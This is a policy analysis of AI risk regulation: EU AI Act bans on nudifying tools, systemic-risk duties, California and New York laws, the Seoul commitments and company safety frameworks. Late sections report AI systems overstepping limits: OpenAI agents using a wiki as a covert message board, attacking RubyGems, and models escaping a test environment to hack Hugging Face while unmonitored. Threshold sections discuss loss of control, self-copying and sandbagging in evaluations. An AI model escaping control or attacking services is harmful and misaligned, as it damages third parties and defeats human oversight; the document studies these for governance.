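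This makes the new bans less absolute than a ban on a practice that is wrong by its nature. Under the Act, creating a sexual deepfake without consent is wrong whatever tool is used, but the tool itself may be on the market if its provider has controlled it well enough. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments similarly described risks as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In the EU, though, a regulator can reject a provider's judgement that its safeguards are adequate.

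The standard for adequate safeguards is less clear. According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it, which seems stricter, and neither passage gives an acceptable failure rate. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would still let through 1,000 images in a million attempts. Because adequacy depends on the state of the art, an image editor that complies today might not comply in two years if better filters become standard.

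Open models are a particular difficulty because a company loses most of its ability to monitor users and close accounts once people download the model. The recitals therefore require only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a system was released. The test also excludes outcomes that need significant technical modification, so a developer is probably not responsible if somebody retrains its open model to remove the safeguards. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommended before the bans took effect that they should also cover the misuse of such models.

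Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photographer who uses a poorly protected editor to retouch landscapes does not break the ban, and neither does someone whose editor produces a nude by accident. But a deployer who deliberately bypasses a good filter to make such material does break it, even if the provider has complied.

### The first days of the ban

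Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudifying sites were still online on 2 December, the day the new bans took effect. Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz had examined the ten most popular sites and could reach nine from at least two EU countries. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

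A site that is online is not necessarily illegal, because an app designed to make nude pictures of real people can apparently be lawful if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. In Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), researchers therefore tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to each. Eight removed items of her clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard they found was a box that users tick to confirm that they have consent.

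The woman in the test picture did not exist, so nobody's rights were at stake. But the tick comes from the person uploading the photograph, so it is hard to see how a regulator could accept it as reliable evidence that the person pictured consented. Green MEPs, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research, which may explain why it appeared on the first day. It is too early to judge enforcement from this research.

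The ban may be hard to enforce. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI office was only five months old. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU, which an authority may struggle to trace or punish.

The fines may not deter small operators either. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, not the higher. Under this rule, a nudifying site with annual sales of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

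Large companies face a stronger enforcer. The Omnibus makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. Grok would probably fall into this group. The office can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to a system and impose fines. If national authorities ask it to act against a system it supervises, it must tell them within four months whether it will.

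The Commission has also put pressure on companies that help people find nudifying apps. Under the Digital Services Act, it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking whether such apps were available or spreading on their services and what they had done about it, as reported in Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Shultz and colleagues want to go further and give app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve.

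Providers also lack final guidance on the new bans. On 2 December the Commission published draft guidelines on them, to supplement its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, providers have to judge for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate, even though the bans and the fines already apply.

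## How does the law treat catastrophic AI risk if it does not ban it?

The EU AI Act covers weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control in its chapter on general-purpose AI models, not in Article 5, which lists banned practices. Developers may build and sell even the most capable models, but they must identify and reduce large-scale dangers. California and New York have taken a similar approach, and their laws also set numerical thresholds for what counts as catastrophic.

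### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely, for example from one model to the products built on it.

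Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risk. A model might make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit flaws in software, interfere with critical infrastructure, or make copies of itself. The recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. But the list includes disinformation, discrimination and loss of privacy, so a systemic risk need not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Neither the definition nor the recital specifies a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a probability.

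### Which models the rules cover

Under *Article 51*, a model falls under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers. A computer performing a billion billion of these every second would need almost four months to reach that total.

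Training compute is a crude proxy for danger because it doesn't measure what a model can do or who will use it. As methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities with less compute, so a model below the compute threshold today may be as capable as one that was well above it two years ago.

Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, although it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose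 AI models*, 2025). Crossing the threshold usually brings extra duties, but it doesn't make a model unacceptable.

Those duties may extend to models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they have never released it. This matters because such a model could still be stolen or escape its developer's control.

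### What their developers must do

*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from developing, selling or using it.
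- They must record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

The article does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Until official European standards exist, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice or by showing the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

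The code published on 10 July 2025 is more specific. Independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) wrote its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The chapter commits signatories to decide explicitly whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and to go ahead only if it is. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

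### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

Suppose a company that has signed the code wants to release a new model, and its staff worry that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company begins by identifying the model's systemic risks. It has to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Sexual deepfakes are among the code's examples, so an image generator could raise questions under this part of the Act as well as under Article 5. Whatever else the company finds, it must always examine four risks:

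- **Weapons:** the model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making them feasible for people who lack the expertise.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

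For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen and gathers evidence from sources such as research papers, past incidents and experts. It then tests the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

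The company uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the estimate in numbers or in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. This flexibility is understandable, because nobody has good statistics on AI-assisted pandemics, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether one company's "moderate" is another's "critical".

The company compares the results with risk tiers, which it must already have defined in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do (capability thresholds), though a company may also include estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a model might reach one tier if it can explain published research, and a higher one if it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The framework must also outline the safeguards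 each tier would require and estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier.

When the company applies the tiers, it must leave a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the test, tests that miss something, and safeguards that users get around. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Suppose the higher tier begins when a model completes 60% of the steps in a laboratory exercise, and the new model completes 55%. A company with a ten-point margin would treat the model as having reached the tier, but one with a three-point margin would not.

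Finally, the company decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they are, it may proceed. If any is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must first reduce the risk. It must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment, and it may have to withhold the model, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall a model already on sale. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so in principle a company might have to stop training.

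This rule is strict on paper, because a signatory that considers a risk unacceptable cannot go ahead just because the model would also be useful or profitable. But "unacceptable" describes the model in its present state, so the company could release the same model a month later if better filters led it to judge the risk acceptable.

Before the company puts the model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results. The office also receives the company's unredacted framework. The public sees only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

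The code also requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that risk management works. Separating these roles matters because the managers who want to launch a model may not be the best judges of whether it is safe.

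### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few that provide the most advanced models. xAI signed that chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright.

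Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code does go into more detail than Article 55, which mentions neither tiers nor safety margins. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show this another way. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

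### What the Commission can order

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under Article 93, the Commission can now ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

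The article calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with 7% for a prohibited practice. A large company could therefore face a bigger fine for tracking its employees' emotions than for neglecting the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon. The power to take a model off the market may matter more to such a company than either fine.

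Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

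On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software. The same day, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but did not announce a recall.

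OpenAI had filed a report with the Commission about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. In November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

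### California puts a number on catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

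- given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than such a model. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook would therefore not pose a catastrophic risk merely because a poisoner could use the information.

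These figures are clearer than anything in the EU's definition, but they describe only the severity of the harm. For likelihood, the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so the figures do not amount to a risk threshold. The words "single incident" also exclude a series of smaller harms, even if together they cause far more than 50 deaths.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

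The law doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But the law gives the attorney general no clear power to reject a framework because its thresholds are too lax, so a developer that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework.

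### New York drops its bar on release

New York nearly went further with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

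Even this version would not have banned a class of model, because a developer could have released a very capable one if its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. But a court, rather than the developer, would have made the final judgement. Developers could fairly object that they would not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable. However, courts apply similar tests to other dangerous products, and a company that expects its model to contribute to a hundred deaths should arguably have to do more than publish a report.

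New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amendments, which followed in 2026, removed the bar on release, and with it the state's power to stop a developer from risking a catastrophe. They also replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

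California Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a similar prohibition in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

The federal government could challenge both state laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. The order did not itself repeal either law, because only Congress or the courts can override a state law.

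### Where this leaves the decision

Britain's nuclear regulator publishes the yearly risk of death above which it considers a site unacceptable. The EU, California and New York define the harm their AI laws address but set no such level. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and is the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. There is a practical case for leaving these steps to developers, who know their models best.

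The EU gives its regulator more power to challenge a developer's judgment than the two states do. The Commission can test a model itself, reject the developer's reasoning and have the model withdrawn. But it has to justify this for each model separately, without a legal limit to cite. Two signatories could test equally capable models, choose different safety margins and reach opposite decisions about release, and the code has no rule for deciding which of them was wrong.

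## What did companies promise in Seoul, and what thresholds have they set?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to set their own risk thresholds as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain and South Korea hosted the summit as a follow-up to a 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in England. The companies made this promise more than a year before the EU's code of practice asked developers to define risk tiers.

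### Who signed, and who delivered

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

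The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20, which explains why some sources give 16 and others 20. Two of the newcomers were the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, and the other two appear to be the American firms Magic and Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies that had done so by March 2025 in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though xAI's framework was a draft. Of the others, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The remaining six had published nothing of the kind: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology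 Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

### What the companies promised

The companies' central promise, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The sentence leaves out who makes that judgment. In practice, each company does, and it also decides which risks are severe and what mitigation is adequate.

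Under the commitments, a company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it can define the thresholds in terms of a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so it could comply without stating a probability.

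As under the EU's code, the words "unless adequately mitigated" allow a company to release a dangerous model once it judges that its filters and monitoring have reduced the risk enough. The commitments rule out a certain level of danger remaining after safeguards, but they don't prohibit any capability in itself.

This is a problem for most companies, because they use capability thresholds. In Seoul, they promised to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the "residual" risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. Safeguards can bring a risk back below a threshold, but they usually can't do this for a capability, because adding a filter doesn't make the underlying model less capable. A company can therefore use a capability threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but it needs another test to decide whether those safeguards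 are enough.

The companies' strongest promise is that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Because this covers development as well as deployment, a company that took it literally might have to stop training a model it never planned to sell.

The commitments give outsiders a modest role. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so Mistral AI would consult France and Zhipu would consult China. The same models could harm people in other countries, but the commitments don't require companies to consult those countries' governments. Each company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing its risks,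 so a company could technically meet this requirement by stating that outsiders play no part.

Finally, the companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain their reasons publicly. This is sensible because a test can become obsolete within months. But it also allows a company to loosen a threshold, and it is hard to tell from the commitments how far it could go before breaking them.

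Supporters saw the pledge as a first step. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed it as an agreement to set "red lines", a phrase the commitments don't use. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the companies' promise to halt dangerous models, but said regulation would have to accompany the pledge.

### What governments promised

The next day at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan. China attended the summit but did not sign.

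The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". For example, they said a model might cross such a threshold if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

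"Severe" is a weaker word than "intolerable", because a severe risk calls for attention while an intolerable one is a reason to stop. The ministers did not promise to stop anyone. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, drew the same distinction in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. She said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

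The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. As it approached, *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from the think tank CFG, urged governments to agree on at least interim thresholds. The summit produced no shared thresholds. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the French hosts had shifted the summit's focus from safety to AI adoption. The summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with priorities such as bridging digital divides and advancing the UN's development goals.

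Companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. Without an international agreement on AI thresholds, they had little to align with beyond older treaties, such as the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

### What OpenAI treats as critical

OpenAI already had a framework when it signed in Seoul. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025, and the company was still using that version's definitions in August 2026.

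OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This threshold is much higher than the one California's SB 53 sets for a catastrophe. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas. At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, the model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A model reaches Critical if it can do any of the following:

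- **Biology and chemistry:** enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious known biological agents, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.
- **Cybersecurity:** find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.
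- **Self-improvement:** fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months.

For all three, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the framework's nearest equivalent to the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all, but the pause ends once OpenAI has specified those protections.

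OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The danger must be measurable because nobody can apply a threshold without a test, but this requirement excludes some of the dangers that worried the ministers in Seoul. OpenAI classes a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown or undermine its own safeguards as a subject for further research, without a High or Critical level.

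OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but top leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

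This clause relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. If terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, and OpenAI could have set looser conditions. But a company that only has to be safer than the least careful developer can end up well below its original standard. It would then treat a level of risk it once considered unacceptable as normal, even though the danger to the public had grown.

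In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but the newer document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The law seems to have led OpenAI to bring the subject back, since the EU's code requires signatories to examine manipulation.

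### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

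Anthropic adjusted the policy several times over the next two years and published a history of the changes. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders.

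By early 2026, the thresholds were getting hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for models that can automate AI research. But the company added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer committed it to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might become less safe, and that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

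Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by Anthropic's own safety goals and a system of regular risk reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The reports are meant to quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models, which is closer to what a nuclear regulator would expect than the old policy was. External reviewers may examine the reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

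Anthropic's policy still sets capability thresholds. One covers AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate take only one. Another covers the production of new chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic revised it again in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The policy no longer requires the company to stop if its safeguards are not ready. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though any company has that freedom even without a policy.

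The blogger TheZvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed the company had broken its commitments by making the change. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, because if Anthropic could not keep such a promise, other companies had no reason to keep theirs.

Anthropic's argument deserves serious consideration because a pause by one company would not remove the danger if competitors reached the same capabilities a few months later with weaker protections. The pausing company might also lose the researchers and influence it needed to make AI safer. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, when there were already several leading developers, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Every other developer could also make Anthropic's argument,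 and if they all did, none would pause.

The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The commitments allow companies to revise their approaches if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But the text presents such revisions as new ways of meeting the agreed outcomes. One of the agreed steps is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold, and there is no exception for a company whose rivals refuse to stop.

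### Google DeepMind, Meta and a Chinese framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control. A model that reaches one of these levels needs stronger security and a review of its safeguards before release, so the levels work mostly like OpenAI's High threshold. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

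Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta began with catastrophic scenarios and asked how much its model would contribute to them. It placed a model in its highest category, and would stop developing it, if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" has much the same effect as OpenAI's clause about rivals, because a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once a competitor's model can do the same.

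In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sets yellow and red lines for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses one needs more safeguards and closer control over who uses it. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing one means suspending development or deployment until the risk has been reduced. The framework borrows the campaigners' phrase, but its red lines work like the Seoul thresholds because a developer can get back below them by adding safeguards. The Shanghai laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments.

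### How well the frameworks define tolerable risk

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes risk management in AI, examined all 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. The researchers published the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

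The companies scored poorly, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Anthropic's score is from before it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues describe as the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. Defining a tolerance is close to what the companies promised in Seoul, which was to state when a risk becomes intolerable. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. A company that never states its tolerance still applies one whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't examine an unwritten limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

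The study found several other weaknesses:

- Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say.
- Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry's standards slip together.
- Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.
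- Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Most of these frameworks were less than two years old, while nuclear engineers have had decades to collect data on failures. But they point out that a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers in each area would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where companies can copy arrangements such as audits and risk officers from other industries without waiting for new science.

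SaferAI scored the companies against an approach to risk management that one of the study's authors had helped develop, and a different benchmark might have produced a different ranking. The researchers also scored what companies had written, not what they did or how well it worked, so a careless company with a detailed document might outscore a careful one with a short document. Even so, the finding on risk tolerance is persuasive, because it concerns something the companies had specifically agreed to put in writing.

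### Did a threshold or an event make OpenAI stop?

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, which gives a rare chance to see how thresholds work in practice.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its research clusters, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and then checked each job before letting it resume.

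OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model called Astra, which had not been involved in the attack. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. News reports mostly emphasised the attack. For example, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down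 Its AI Training* (2026) linked the pause to the model that had escaped.

It is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed, but the attack came first, and OpenAI had already stopped a good deal of work before it had any doubts about Astra's rating. The attack also revealed a problem that the thresholds had missed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

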